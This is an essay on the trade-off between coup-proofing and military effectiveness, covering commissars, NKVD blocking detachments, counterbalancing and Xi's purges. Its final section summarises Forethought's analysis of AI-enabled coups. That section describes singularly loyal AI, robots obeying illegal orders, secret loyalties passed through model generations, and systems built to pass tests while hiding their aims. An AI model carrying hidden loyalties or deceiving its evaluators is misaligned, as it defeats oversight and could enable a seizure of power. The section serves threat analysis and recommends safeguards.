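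The commander and the political officer have separate chains of superiors, so the political officer answers to the political officer of the next higher unit, not to the commander beside him. Outside observers disagree about how much power this gives him. According to the US Army assessment, he reports on the commander's loyalty but does not contribute to the commander's formal evaluation. Lim thinks that he does comment on the commander's performance to the commander's superior. Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, believes that political officers tend to dominate because they control promotions, awards and the security files on everyone in the unit, including the commander. Other scholars cited by Lim believe that commanders tend to dominate, partly because they and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committee. If commanders worry about their files, they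 may defer to the political officer long before anything comes to a vote.

Chinese political officers generally know more about fighting than the commissars of 1918. Many began their careers as junior commanders. Those in the navy study operations and must pass examinations in them. During a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in March 1988, the political commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the fighting.

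The US Army assessment lists four strengths of the system. It keeps the army loyal to the Party and gives the troops a common purpose. Oversight by a second leader discourages corruption and abuse of power, and political officers can spot and address morale problems early. The assessment also lists three weaknesses. The need for agreement can delay decisions, especially in fast-moving situations, though the PLA has rules to limit this and is exploring the use of artificial intelligence to speed up decisions. Disputes between the two leaders can divide a unit, and a preference for loyalty over expertise can hold back new ideas about how to fight.

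It also suggests that an enemy could exploit these weaknesses by targeting the second approver, either provoking quarrels between commander and political officer or slowing the committee down with confusing information.

Wortzel's evidence bears on the last of the three weaknesses. In 2022 four Chinese officers published an article on mission command, the Western practice of giving a subordinate a goal and letting him decide how to achieve it. They supported their case with quotations from Engels, Mao and Xi Jinping, which Wortzel reads as protection against political criticism. Officers who need such protection to discuss initiative in a journal may also hesitate to act on their own in the field.

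None of this evidence comes from battle. The US Army's account relies heavily on Chinese regulations, handbooks and encyclopaedias, some of them decades old, and China has not fought a large war since 1979. Cathey (1971), in *Who is the Commissar*, remarked that American officers already assumed the system was bad for efficiency. The claim about loyalty is no better supported, given how many senior officers China's leaders have purged since 2022.

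### Welfare, morale and advice

Political officers spend much of their time on work other than surveillance. In the 1920s, they set up schools to teach Red Army soldiers to read. O'Grady writes that their successors ran libraries and sports competitions, explained the news, trained men on their weapons and helped with family problems. Connolly compares the zampolit to an American chaplain and notes that in many units, advice on hygiene and heavy drinking took up a disproportionate share of the zampolit's time. Chinese political officers do much of the work that sergeants do in Western armies. This work could plausibly help a unit hold together under fire, which is the first of the three tasks by which Talmadge judges armies.

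But a political officer can do all of this without a veto over orders. The Soviet Union kept its political officers after 1942 but made them subordinate to commanders. North Vietnam's political officers generally left combat decisions to the commander, and its army fought well. Taiwan, which once had powerful commissars, now forbids them to interfere in operations. Narang and Talmadge found that political indoctrination made no significant difference to who won wars, which also suggests that lectures on ideology are fairly harmless in themselves. The veto is what slows an army down, but a government needs it if it wants to employ commanders it distrusts.

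Lim argues that Western armies could learn from the Chinese system. The United States won many battles in Vietnam and the Middle East without achieving its political aims, and he thinks a political officer could help a commander connect the two. He adds that American commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and advice from diplomats on their staffs. Most military decisions are not urgent, so waiting for a second opinion often does little harm, and a rule for emergencies can cover the urgent ones.

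Lim's ideal commissar, however, would be closer to a senior adviser than to an equal under dual command. He would serve at brigade level or above, could be one rank below the commander, and would concentrate on political aims instead of Party discipline. This avoids most of the usual objections to commissars, but he would lack the power to stop a disloyal commander, and the Bolsheviks wanted commissars for that purpose.

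Political officers may also monitor commanders less well as they work more closely with them. Connolly found that by about 1980 the Soviet commander and his political officer, the zampolit, needed each other. The commander answered for his unit's political training as well as its fighting, the zampolit's work affected how the unit scored, and both men's careers depended on the result. Connolly welcomed this as a source of cooperation, but it also gave the zampolit a reason to hide the unit's failings from the Party.

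### Why the effect is hard to measure

Direct measurements of how commissars affect an army's fighting power are scarce. The Soviet government introduced and abolished them by decree across the whole army, so there were no similar regiments without commissars to compare with those that had them. Between 1925 and the early 1930s some units had single command while others did not, but the country was mostly at peace, and the army had picked the single-command units for the reliability of their commanders.

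The remaining evidence is mostly testimony and reasoning. The decree of October 1942 is probably the most telling piece, because a government in the middle of a desperate war had little to gain from criticising its own Party's representatives. But the government argued only that commissars had outlived their purpose, and credited them with a decisive part in building the Red Army during the civil war. This fits the idea that dual command slows down an army whose officers are trustworthy, but can be worthwhile for a regime that has no such officers yet. Nobody has established how much ground or how many men armies have lost because of dual command. Researchers have been able to measure more about another group that monitored the Red Army, the secret police officers attached to its combat divisions.

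## How do soldiers fight when their own side's security service watches them?

During the war with Germany, officers of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, served inside the Red Army's combat divisions, first in Special Sections and later in a counterintelligence service called SMERSH. They could detain and punish deserters and stragglers without a military tribunal. Some also commanded blocking detachments, which waited behind the front to stop Soviet soldiers from retreating or deserting.

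*Vladimir O. Dajnes* (Edele, 2012), a review of a Russian history of these detachments, traces them to the Civil War that followed the revolution. They reappeared five days after Germany invaded in June 1941, at first as a kind of military police in the rear. That summer whole units fled, and regimental commanders and the NKVD officers beside them began to form mobile squads closer to the fighting. In September the high command allowed these squads to use weapons to stop fleeing troops. Stalin's Order No. 227 of July 1942 extended the practice to whole armies. The detachments mattered less once the Red Army was advancing, and Stalin abolished them in October 1944.

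Desertion is a different problem from a coup, because a deserter only wants to get away from the war. A line of armed men behind an infantry regiment can stop him but does little to stop officers from plotting. The Special Sections also looked for disloyal soldiers, so their work overlapped with coup-proofing. But their record is mainly evidence of how soldiers behave when their own side threatens them, and only indirect evidence of how much fighting power an army loses by guarding against coups.

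### How fear could reduce both flight and initiative

In *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, Lyall and Zhukov (2025) study violence and threats that military authorities use against their own soldiers outside the normal system of military justice. They expect such coercion to lead both reluctant and eager soldiers to do roughly what their orders require. A reluctant soldier who thinks he will be shot for running away has a reason to stay. An eager soldier may become more cautious because he fears that any unusual conduct, even bravery, could get him into trouble.

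Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, make a similar prediction about soldiers who saw state repression before the war, but explain the loss of initiative differently. In their model, repression makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state and makes him expect punishment if he does less than he is told.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that orders require an effort of 10. Repression lowers every soldier's willingness by 1, but fear of punishment makes a soldier who would rather do less than ordered settle halfway between his own willingness and the order. A reluctant soldier's willingness drops from 4 to 3, but fear raises his effort to 6.5. An eager soldier's willingness drops from 14 to 13, and fear has no effect on him because he still does more than ordered. The gap between their efforts shrinks from 10 to 6.5.

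In this model resentment reduces soldiers' initiative, whereas Lyall and Zhukov attribute the loss to fear. If resentment is the cause, an army might preserve initiative by punishing only soldiers who flee, provided the others thought this fair. If eager soldiers also fear punishment for standing out, the army would have to convince them that they would not be punished for taking risks.

### The Red Army's personnel records

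To test their prediction, Lyall and Zhukov followed 1,048 Red Army divisions over the 48 months from June 1941 to May 1945. They used the service histories of 25,079 NKVD officers to count how many were in each division each month. A division had ten on average, or about one for every 1,376 soldiers, and the most in any division was 243. The count leaves out political officers, so the results don't show the effects of commissars or dual command.

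They then compared these counts with the fates of about 8.5 million soldiers. Their model gives each division, battle and month its own baseline. A division that always had many deserters, or a month in which the whole army was collapsing, therefore cannot produce the result by itself. Among the men who left a division in a given month, doubling the number of NKVD officers went with:

- a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share who were missing
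- a fall of 0.2 points in the share recorded as prisoners, and of 0.06 points in the share who deserted
- a rise of 0.52 points in the share killed

The share of soldiers decorated for valour fell by 0.34 points.

The number of men reported missing is a reasonable measure of flight and surrender in the Red Army, because its commanders usually recorded captured men as missing. In August 1941 Stalin had equated capture with treason and made prisoners' families liable to arrest. A Russian defence official later estimated that 4.5 million of the five million missing had been taken prisoner.

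The NKVD sent more officers to divisions where it probably expected men to run, such as infantry divisions and those with many peasants or ethnic minorities. This should have given closely watched divisions a higher share of missing men, so their lower share is fairly convincing evidence that the watching worked. The effect is also sizeable, since only about 12 percent of departures were men who had gone missing.

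The evidence that watching soldiers led to more deaths is weaker. Lyall and Zhukov calculate that for every two men the NKVD kept from fleeing, three more died, but they seem to have applied the percentages to the wrong totals. The 1.4 and 0.52 percentage points are shares of everyone who left the division, including men discharged or transferred. About 1,100 to 1,400 men left in an average month, which would mean 16 to 19 fewer missing men and six or seven more deaths.

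Even the increase in deaths may not be real, because when one share of departures falls, the others combined must rise. If the missing fell from 12 percent of departures to 10.6 percent and exactly as many men died as before, the share killed would still rise from 39.6 percent to about 40.2, slightly more than the increase Lyall and Zhukov found. Their online *Appendices* also show that the result for deaths is no longer statistically significant once the model allows for the number of NKVD officers in neighbouring divisions.

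The fall in medals is more robust but small, since about 16 percent of soldiers received a decoration for valour in an average month. Medals are also an imperfect measure of initiative, because a commander with many NKVD officers around him may have nominated fewer men for fear of questions about them.

The number of NKVD officers measures surveillance in general, not blocking detachments in particular. The number peaked in 1945, after Stalin had abolished the detachments. Edele's account also suggests that field commanders increasingly ran the detachments themselves from the autumn of 1941.

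### Two divisions at Leningrad

In September 1941 the 168th and 90th Rifle Divisions were retreating towards Leningrad side by side. They belonged to the same army and had similar numbers of men and guns, but the 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. Lyall and Zhukov chose this pair from the ten pairs of otherwise similar divisions that differed most in NKVD presence in defensive battles, partly because good records survive for both.

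The 168th held together much better. Its NKVD officers set up checkpoints on the roads to Leningrad and sent fleeing men back to the front. In October it established a defensive perimeter of 12 to 15 kilometres and launched three counterattacks in just over a week. A German prisoner spoke of a "frightful division that wasn't afraid of artillery or mortar fire".

The 90th ignored orders to counterattack, and some of its men put on civilian clothes to slip past German patrols. It recorded only one counterattack in six weeks. Three of its commanders died in battle within about three months, and a tribunal sentenced another to hard labour for cowardice and poor performance. By 10 October, according to one report, it had only 600 men available for duty. Its many requests for help included one for more men for its Special Section.

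| Share of recorded departures, October 1941 | 168th (57 NKVD officers) | 90th (one NKVD officer) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Missing | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| Prisoners | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Decorated for valour | 1.8% | 5.0% |

These figures, which Lyall and Zhukov (2024) give in full in the paper's manuscript, come from 437 records for the 168th and 381 for the 90th. They imply about 148 deaths in the 168th and 72 in the 90th, so in this case the watched division lost more men as well as a larger share.

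Its commander, General Andrey Bondarev, was partly responsible. He ordered repeated local attacks without artillery preparation, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought the preparation necessary. Lyall and Zhukov argue that the NKVD's presence encouraged such tactics. A commander who can force his men forward has less need to give them a good chance of surviving. The 90th's commanders, by contrast, stayed on the defensive partly because they feared that men would slip away during an advance. If so, coercion does some of its harm by affecting the decisions of officers who can rely on it.

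Many of the 90th's soldiers fought hard to escape encirclement, and they acted on their own because nobody was in control. The unit's medals are therefore not clear evidence of initiative on the army's behalf.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the NKVD. The 90th was short of officers, lost contact with its regiments and practically had to be rebuilt in mid-September. A division in that state might have collapsed even with 57 NKVD officers.

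### Soldiers from places that had suffered repression

In a 2022 manuscript, Rozenas and colleagues studied individual soldiers, using the records of about 11.6 million men born in Soviet Russia. For each man, they counted the political arrests before the war within ten kilometres of his birthplace. Stalin's police targeted particular regions, classes and ethnic groups, so the study compares men born within the same 25-by-25-kilometre square, where it was largely arbitrary who was arrested. It also controls for factors such as ethnicity and the amount of farmland nearby.

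Compared with a man from a place with no arrests, a man from a place with 32 was:

- 1.8 percentage points more likely to be killed or seriously wounded, against an average of 21 percent
- about 0.4 points less likely to flee, surrender, go missing or be punished, against an average of 26 percent
- 0.7 points less likely to receive a medal for valour, against an average of 18 percent

A second comparison was of men born on either side of borders between regions with more and less zealous police. The effects were larger and in the same directions. In both comparisons, the result for flight was only marginally significant.

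This is better evidence of extra deaths than the figures for divisions, because each percentage is a share of all soldiers, not only of those who left. Deaths and injuries also rose several times as much as flight fell, so the increase cannot be due only to men staying in the line who would otherwise have run.

Rozenas and colleagues found little sign that these differences arose because the army treated the men worse, by giving them dangerous jobs and denying them medals. Men from heavily repressed places were no less likely to be promoted and no more likely to serve in the infantry. When the researchers compared men who served in the same unit at the same time, those from heavily repressed places were still more likely to be killed or wounded and less likely to flee, though the effect on deaths and injuries fell by more than half. The difference in medals almost disappeared, so the evidence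 for lost initiative is weaker than the evidence for obedience.

Repression before the war also seems to have made the NKVD's threats more believable. Lyall and Zhukov found that a larger NKVD contingent was associated with fewer missing and captured men only in divisions whose soldiers came from places with above-average repression. In other divisions, the contingent's size had no clear effect on either. A security service may get less obedience from soldiers who have never seen it carry out its threats.

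### Other armies

Armies other than the Soviet Union's have used blocking detachments. Lyall and Zhukov report in a research presentation that a third of armies in wars since 1800 have used them. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have described "barrier troops" who would not let them leave their positions.

To see whether the Soviet pattern holds elsewhere, Lyall and Zhukov examined 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had more men killed and wounded, and lost more men relative to the enemy's losses. These results hold when Second World War battles are excluded, and most use casualty counts, which avoids the problem with shares. Armies with blocking detachments also had fewer missing men, but this finding depends on which battles the sample includes, and the *Appendices* call the evidence on flight outside the Soviet case "inconclusive".

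Armies that used blocking detachments won 27.8 percent of their wars and lost 42 percent, while armies without them won 37.3 percent and lost 30 percent. When Lyall and Zhukov allowed for national power, democracy and other differences, the gap in the chance of winning grew from 9.5 percentage points to about 50.

The larger figure is hard to take literally, since armies without blocking detachments won only 37.3 percent of the time. The model sets a separate baseline for each of 90 countries but has only 191 cases, about two per country. It can estimate the effect of blocking detachments only from countries that used them in some wars and not in others, and there cannot be many. The margin of error runs from about 10 to 90 percentage points.

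An army that is already losing has more deserters to stop and may turn to coercion as a last gamble, so Lyall and Zhukov do not claim that blocking detachments cause defeat. The Red Army adopted its detachments during a catastrophic retreat and went on to win, though Lyall and Zhukov believe that coercion increased its losses. They also warn against treating such methods as a sign that an army is about to collapse, because coercion can hold it together for longer than outsiders expect. But an army that depends on fear is vulnerable to attacks on its blocking detachments, because the soldiers in front of them are free to run if the detachments are destroyed.

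## Can a state have both a loyal army and an effective one?

North Vietnam's party leaders managed to have forces that were both loyal and effective, and so did Saddam Hussein with the Republican Guard in the last years of his war with Iran. Political scientists have suggested several more general ways out of the trade-off. Some would make a skilled army less dangerous to its ruler. Others accept a weak army and try to compensate with a second force, allies or better weapons.

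### Control that does not weaken the army

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some methods of political control leave an army's fighting power intact or even increase it. Talmadge's dissertation gives supporting examples. Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both kept intense personal control over their officers, and their armies fought very well. Under the military junta, Argentina's army was free of civilian meddling but still wasn't effective. China's Communist Party has controlled its army closely for decades. That army performed excellently against the United States in 1950 and India in 1962, but rather poorly against Vietnam, a much smaller neighbour, in 1979.

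The amount of control a leader has over the army therefore explains little about how well it fights, which fits Talmadge's view that the purpose of the control matters more. A leader may interfere to prevent a coup, but also to remove incompetent officers or make training more realistic.

These examples are weaker evidence about loyalty. Ben-Gurion led a democracy and had little reason to fear a coup. Hitler had more reason, and in July 1944 a group of his officers tried to kill him and seize power. Germany shows that a closely controlled army can fight well, but not that the control made it loyal. Leaving the army alone doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Talmadge cites Pakistan's army as having become professional and fairly effective with little civilian control, but it has also overthrown several governments.

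A ruler who wants an army that is both loyal and effective needs a source of loyalty that does not interfere with promotion, training, command or information, such as sharing power. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) examines dictators who depend on armed supporters. If the army is professional, its commanders can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps and threaten to remove one who doesn't. The dictator's best strategy is then to accept institutions that oblige him to consult other officers. He no longer needs to keep the army weak, but he gives up some of his power and is safe only while he continues to share it.

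A ruler can also look for support outside the army. *Rethinking Coup Risk* claims that African leaders who ally with established rural elites and win support in several regions face a lower risk of a coup than leaders who cater to the cities. Such support would protect a ruler without any change to the army. But the causation could be reversed, since a leader who is already secure has more time to build a broad coalition.

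Officers may also come to believe in the regime. *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* (Herspring, 1999) compares the Soviet and East German armies and finds that Huntington's idea of subjective control accurately described the Soviet army of the early 1920s. As Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values, they and the party's representatives became less hostile to each other, and the party relied more on what Huntington called objective control.

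This took years, and it did not protect Soviet officers from Stalin, who purged them in 1937–38 even though most senior commanders had long been Party members. A ruler benefits from his officers' loyalty only if he believes they are loyal. If he cannot tell whether they are, he may put a loyal army under the same restrictions as a disloyal one.

### A second force to resist coups

Counterbalancing is supposed to protect a ruler without requiring him to trust the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested it with data on states' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. She explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, so they could not show whether counterbalancing was the reason. Her study also included rulers who fell. She also recorded who supervised each force, how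 it was equipped and where it was deployed, which helps identify the forces that could actually have opposed the army.

De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with other armed forces, but no less common. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. In her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she attributes new attempts to resentment in the regular army.

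Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts would succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2 percent. A guard force that cuts the success rate to 30 percent lowers his risk to 1.2 percent. But if creating the guard raises the chance of an attempt to 10 percent in the first year, his risk that year is 3 percent, one percentage point higher than without the guard. At a reduction of 0.8 points a year after that, he needs more than another year to offset the added risk.

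The guard may not have caused the rise in attempts. Rulers may create a guard because they sense a plot, and the plotters might have acted anyway.

De Bruin finds in her case studies that a second force stops coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back, rather than by making it harder for plotters in different forces to coordinate. If she is right, a ruler gains little safety by forbidding his guard and his regular army to talk to each other or train together. He could drop those restrictions, which do a lot of harm in battle, and still have a force willing to defend him. The risk is that guards who often train with the regulars might come to sympathise with them and stand aside when they rebel.

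Few rulers seem willing to rely on a guard in this way because, as Talmadge argues, even a good one might lose to an effective professional army. De Bruin's results make that fear more reasonable. If a guard does not discourage coup attempts, the ruler must expect it to have to fight one day, and he will want the army it faces to be weak.

The timing of counterbalancing may also increase the harm it does to military effectiveness. Sudduth argued that an army can deter a ruler from creating a rival force by threatening a coup. A failed coup gives him an opportunity to create one, but Kyzym, using Sierra Leone and Turkey as illustrations, found only a moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups. Many dictators evidently do not take the opportunity or have already divided their forces. A ruler cannot plan for a coup to fail, and when one does, he is unlikely to trust the remaining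 officers enough to leave their training and promotions alone.

### Weapons and allies in place of a better army

A ruler may accept a weak army and protect the state in some other way. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that coup-proofed states facing foreign threats do this by pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances. They reason that coup-proofing reduces the return on each extra dollar spent on the army. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a billion dollars' worth of tanks adds 10 units of strength to an ordinary army but only 4 to a coup-proofed one, whose crews cannot use them well, and that a missile programme for the same price adds 6 units to either. The state with the ordinary army should then buy tanks, while the coup-proofed state should buy missiles.

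They tested this on countries around the world from 1970 to 2001. One measure of coup-proofing was Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number of forces. Another was whether an ethnic minority ruled the country, since such governments tend to fill the army with members of their own group. They examined how these measures related to whether a state sought or had the weapons and whether it had defence pacts, and found support for both predictions.

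In one comparison, the model estimated a 98.4 percent chance that a state under minority rule had nuclear weapons, against 42.6 percent for an otherwise similar state without minority rule. Very few countries have ever had them, so both figures must describe a state with unusually strong reasons to want them. The figures are therefore of little use for judging a typical coup-proofed regime.

Iraq fits the argument well. Brown and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein feared a larger conventional army would endanger him at home, and that his government turned to chemical weapons to support the forces it had. South Africa under white minority rule fits less well, because its army was stronger than its neighbours'. Brown and colleagues reply that it could have been stronger still if it had drawn on the whole population. That is probably true, but it also makes minority rule a poor indicator that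 a state has a weak army to compensate for.

Secret weapons programmes are hard to count. Peru appears on lists of suspected programmes, but Brown and colleagues could not establish whether it had ever sought chemical weapons, even after consulting several experts. They expect that researchers mostly err by missing real programmes, which should make the link between these programmes and coup-proofing harder to find.

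Alliances may be a cause of coup-proofing rather than a result of it. The political scientist Hillel Frisch has argued that a regime with a powerful patron can safely divide its forces because the patron will protect it. If so, coup-proofed states would tend to have allies even if no ruler had sought one to make up for a weak army. South Vietnam's reliance on American troops would fit Frisch's explanation at least as well as the idea that weak armies lead rulers to seek allies.

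An ally also has to be willing, and McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, found that nondemocratic regimes that coup-proof are less likely to form alliances when the potential partner faces a serious threat of its own. Potential partners seem to worry less about having to rescue the regime than about its army being unable to help defend them. Coup-proofing regimes that do form alliances offer their allies more policy concessions when the regimes themselves are in greater danger.

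These results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues, since a weak state can want allies more than other states want it as an ally. Its best chance is a powerful protector that doesn't need its help. A group of threatened neighbours, each hoping the others will fight, is less likely to accept it.

*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) argues that long-term defence agreements with other countries can make a coup less attractive. Such agreements give officers training, equipment, contacts and often seats on joint committees, all of which they could lose if they overthrew the government that signed them. If that is correct, an agreement both improves the army and gives it a reason to stay loyal. But this incentive depends on the partner disapproving of a coup, and the United States tacitly supported the one in Saigon in 1963.

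Nuclear and chemical weapons reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust, though he still has to trust those who control them. A small community like Syria's Alawites could not fill a field army, but it could easily supply the few thousand people needed to guard and launch missiles. However, these weapons are of limited use against many of the enemies a coup-proofed state is likely to face. A nuclear missile could not have stopped the Islamic State from taking Iraqi cities in 2014 without destroying those cities.

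### Advanced technology

*Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World* (Biddle and Zirkle, 1996) compares how Iraq and North Vietnam used advanced air defences, and concludes that relations between rulers and officers determine how much a force gets from complex equipment. A ruler may therefore be unable to make up for badly led soldiers by buying better equipment.

Coup-proofing might do particular harm to air defence because its units depend so heavily on one another. An infantry company can still fire its rifles if the company beside it is incompetent, but a missile battery can do little without warning from a radar. Radar crews report aircraft to a control centre, which combines the reports, works out which targets are real, and assigns each one to a missile battery or a fighter. They have to do this within minutes, while the enemy jams the radars and bombs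 the control centre. Crews need a lot of practice, and they must be able to carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. A ruler who restricts training, keeps decisions at the top and stops units from talking to one another will get little use from his missiles.

The comparison is limited because American aircraft were far more advanced in the Gulf War of 1991 than they had been over North Vietnam, and much better at destroying air defences. North Vietnam's crews also had years to learn from the bombing, while Iraq's had about six weeks. Iraq might have lost most of its air defences quickly even if Saddam had trusted all the officers running them.

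Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. A RAND study for the US Army found that inflexible command, unsuitable tactics and poor training were common in the developing world, and that many states would need more than new hardware to make their armies more effective. Some of those faults come from poverty or inexperience and are unrelated to coups. Iraq's war with Iran is a closer test of the effect of money. Talmadge notes that Iraq had better weapons and stronger allies but achieved little more than a stalemate in most of the first six years.

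Technology could still help if it let a ruler put skilled troops in forces that cannot be used against him. McMahon and Slantchev mention submarines, whose crews he has no reason to leave untrained. This works for a country that can defend itself mainly at sea or in the air, but Iraq, Syria and South Vietnam all faced enemies who came by land.

### Long wars

War may make a ruler safer from his army. Talmadge and Piplani used event history models to estimate how the chance of a coup changes over time and with conditions such as war. They expected wars between states, particularly long ones, to remove many of the opportunities elites have to plot and carry out coups. Officers at the front, for example, are far from the capital and from most of their fellow plotters, and pulling tanks out of the line to march on the palace would leave a gap for the enemy. Talmadge and Piplani found support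 for this in long wars, and no sign that war makes coups more likely, although one might expect heavy losses to turn an army against its ruler.

In McMahon and Slantchev's account, a general stays loyal because he does not want to take over the war. In Talmadge and Piplani's, he stays loyal as long as the war keeps him from organising a coup. This applies even to an officer who hates the ruler and would gladly replace him, though he may wait for peace and act then.

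A ruler who is safer from coups could risk loosening his controls to get a better army, but he has to notice that he is safer and act on it. Talmadge expects even very pressing foreign threats to override the fear of coups "only slowly and partially, if at all". Saddam Hussein took six years to carry out his main reforms and limited them to the Republican Guard. Because the protection from coups comes from long wars, a ruler is also likely to begin a war with his controls still in place, and a country that an invader can overrun in a month will not survive long enough to benefit.

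Rulers can tighten their controls again once the danger has passed. Brown and colleagues report that after Iran had driven back the Iraqi invasion and new commanders had gained experience, Khomeini purged officers who had served the Shah.

The statistical result may also partly reflect which governments last, since more fragile ones may have made peace or fallen before their wars reached the five-year mark. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2020), however, describes weaker states as trapped in a vicious cycle of coups and conflict. The two findings could both be true if long wars keep officers busy while repeated short ones send them home defeated and angry.

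### Removing the trade-off or moving its cost

A ruler can escape the trade-off only if he can let his officers become more skilful without putting himself in more danger. Sharing power, building broad political support and winning officers over to the regime can do this in principle, because they reduce officers' desire to rebel without interfering with their training. North Vietnam is the best-documented example, though its leaders never had to win over an officer corps they feared. A long war can also remove the trade-off, but it does terrible harm and the effect lasts only as long as the war.

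A state that relies on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or most alliances still has a weak army, and it has to make concessions to its allies, spend money on weapons programmes, or lose cities that it cannot defend. Powell uses the term "risk substitution" for a similar exchange, in which African leaders lowered their risk of a coup and accepted a higher risk of civil war. A defence agreement that gives officers a reason to stay loyal is an exception, if it works as its supporters expect.

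Counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds a separate guard to resist coups, may or may not weaken the regular army. A ruler who trusted his guard could let the army train and promote on merit, and so largely avoid the trade-off. In practice, most rulers who build a guard seem to restrict the army as well, and then keep their best troops at home when a war begins. Complex technology usually makes the trade-off worse, because a tightly controlled army wastes more of the equipment it buys.

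The methods that remove the trade-off are the slowest. A ruler who expects a coup this year can recruit a guard or ask a stronger state for protection, but he does not have time to build a party whose officers and politicians have trusted one another for twenty years.

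## Can AI replace officers whose loyalty is in doubt?

Officers have families, factions and ambitions, and an AI system need not have any. If a ruler could command machines that fought well and obeyed only him, he would not have to choose between an able general and a safe one. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier's good judgement is dangerous because he can profit from betrayal. A machine with the same judgement and no wish for money or office would be both able and safe. Machines would also ease the shortage of trusted men that Quinlivan calculated for Syria, since a small community could maintain far more weapons than its members could carry into battle.

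### Forethought's warning

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, treats replacing officers with loyal AI as a danger. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs could be made "singularly loyal", obeying only one person or a small group. They could then stage a coup without persuading anyone else to join. They would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out.

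This could happen without anyone planning it from the start. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a government facing a foreign crisis rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, including ones that would help him seize power.

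Such machines would also solve the problem in Paine's model, where a competent army stands aside during an uprising because it expects to do well under the next government. China's leaders faced similar reluctance in 1989, when senior commanders resisted for weeks before troops moved against the demonstrators in Beijing. A machine has no career to protect under a new government, and it will fire on a crowd when ordered unless someone has built it not to.

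However, the machine may really be serving somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company, and describes how he might do it:

1. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him.
2. He orders those systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. One of these generations designs the army's weapons and communications, which inherit the loyalty.

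Testing the finished product may come too late, because a system with a secret loyalty would already be trying to pass the tests. The army's inspectors may also have weaker AI than the company does, or too little access to the model's training data and inner workings.

The argument that AI could replace officers whose loyalty is in doubt is about future systems. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI model without anyone noticing, because the work needed many people and the deception was easy to discover. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI took over AI research. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models designed to conceal their aims until they could act on them, but only as demonstrations.

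Forethought recommends that governments audit models for secret loyalties, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat would welcome the audits but have little interest in the limit on one person's control, because he wants that control himself.

### China's purges since 2022

No state has yet replaced its officer corps with AI. China is the most useful case because Xi Jinping has removed most of his senior commanders while his army develops AI for many military uses.

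Xi had purged generals before, but a much larger round began in 2023 with the removal of the defence minister, Li Shangfu. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted the purged officers in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By February 2026, China had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022: 19 in 2023 and 2024, 15 in 2025, and two in early 2026. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, for a total of 101.

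The researchers inferred those 65 cases from officers' absences at meetings they should have attended. Some absent officers come back, as Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, did before he was replaced. The true total in February was probably between 36 and 101. Even so, only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder. Acting officers held 23, 12 seemed to be vacant, and the researchers had no information on the other six.

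The most dramatic purges came in early 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the army's top general, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department, on 24 January. Both sat on the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi that commands the armed forces. They lost their seats on the state version of the commission on 28 August, leaving two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Communist Party's leaders approved their expulsion from the Party.

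The Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including Zhang and Liu, at a meeting in October (Lianhe Zaobao, *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems*, 2026). At the same meeting, it promoted the commission's only remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo. He also helps run the army's internal discipline body (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). He has spent his career in that kind of work and has never commanded troops in the field.

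### Corruption, factions or fear of a coup?

The official explanation cites both corruption and disloyalty. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that Zhang and Liu had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party, and taken huge bribes to help others win promotion. The report also claimed that the fight against corruption had made the army more effective in combat.

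If officers have been buying their ranks, removing the people who sold them could improve promotion, one of the four activities through which Talmadge thinks rulers help or harm their armies. China's Rocket Force, which controls the country's nuclear missiles, has lost all four of its past commanders, seemingly in large part because of an investigation into corrupt purchasing there.

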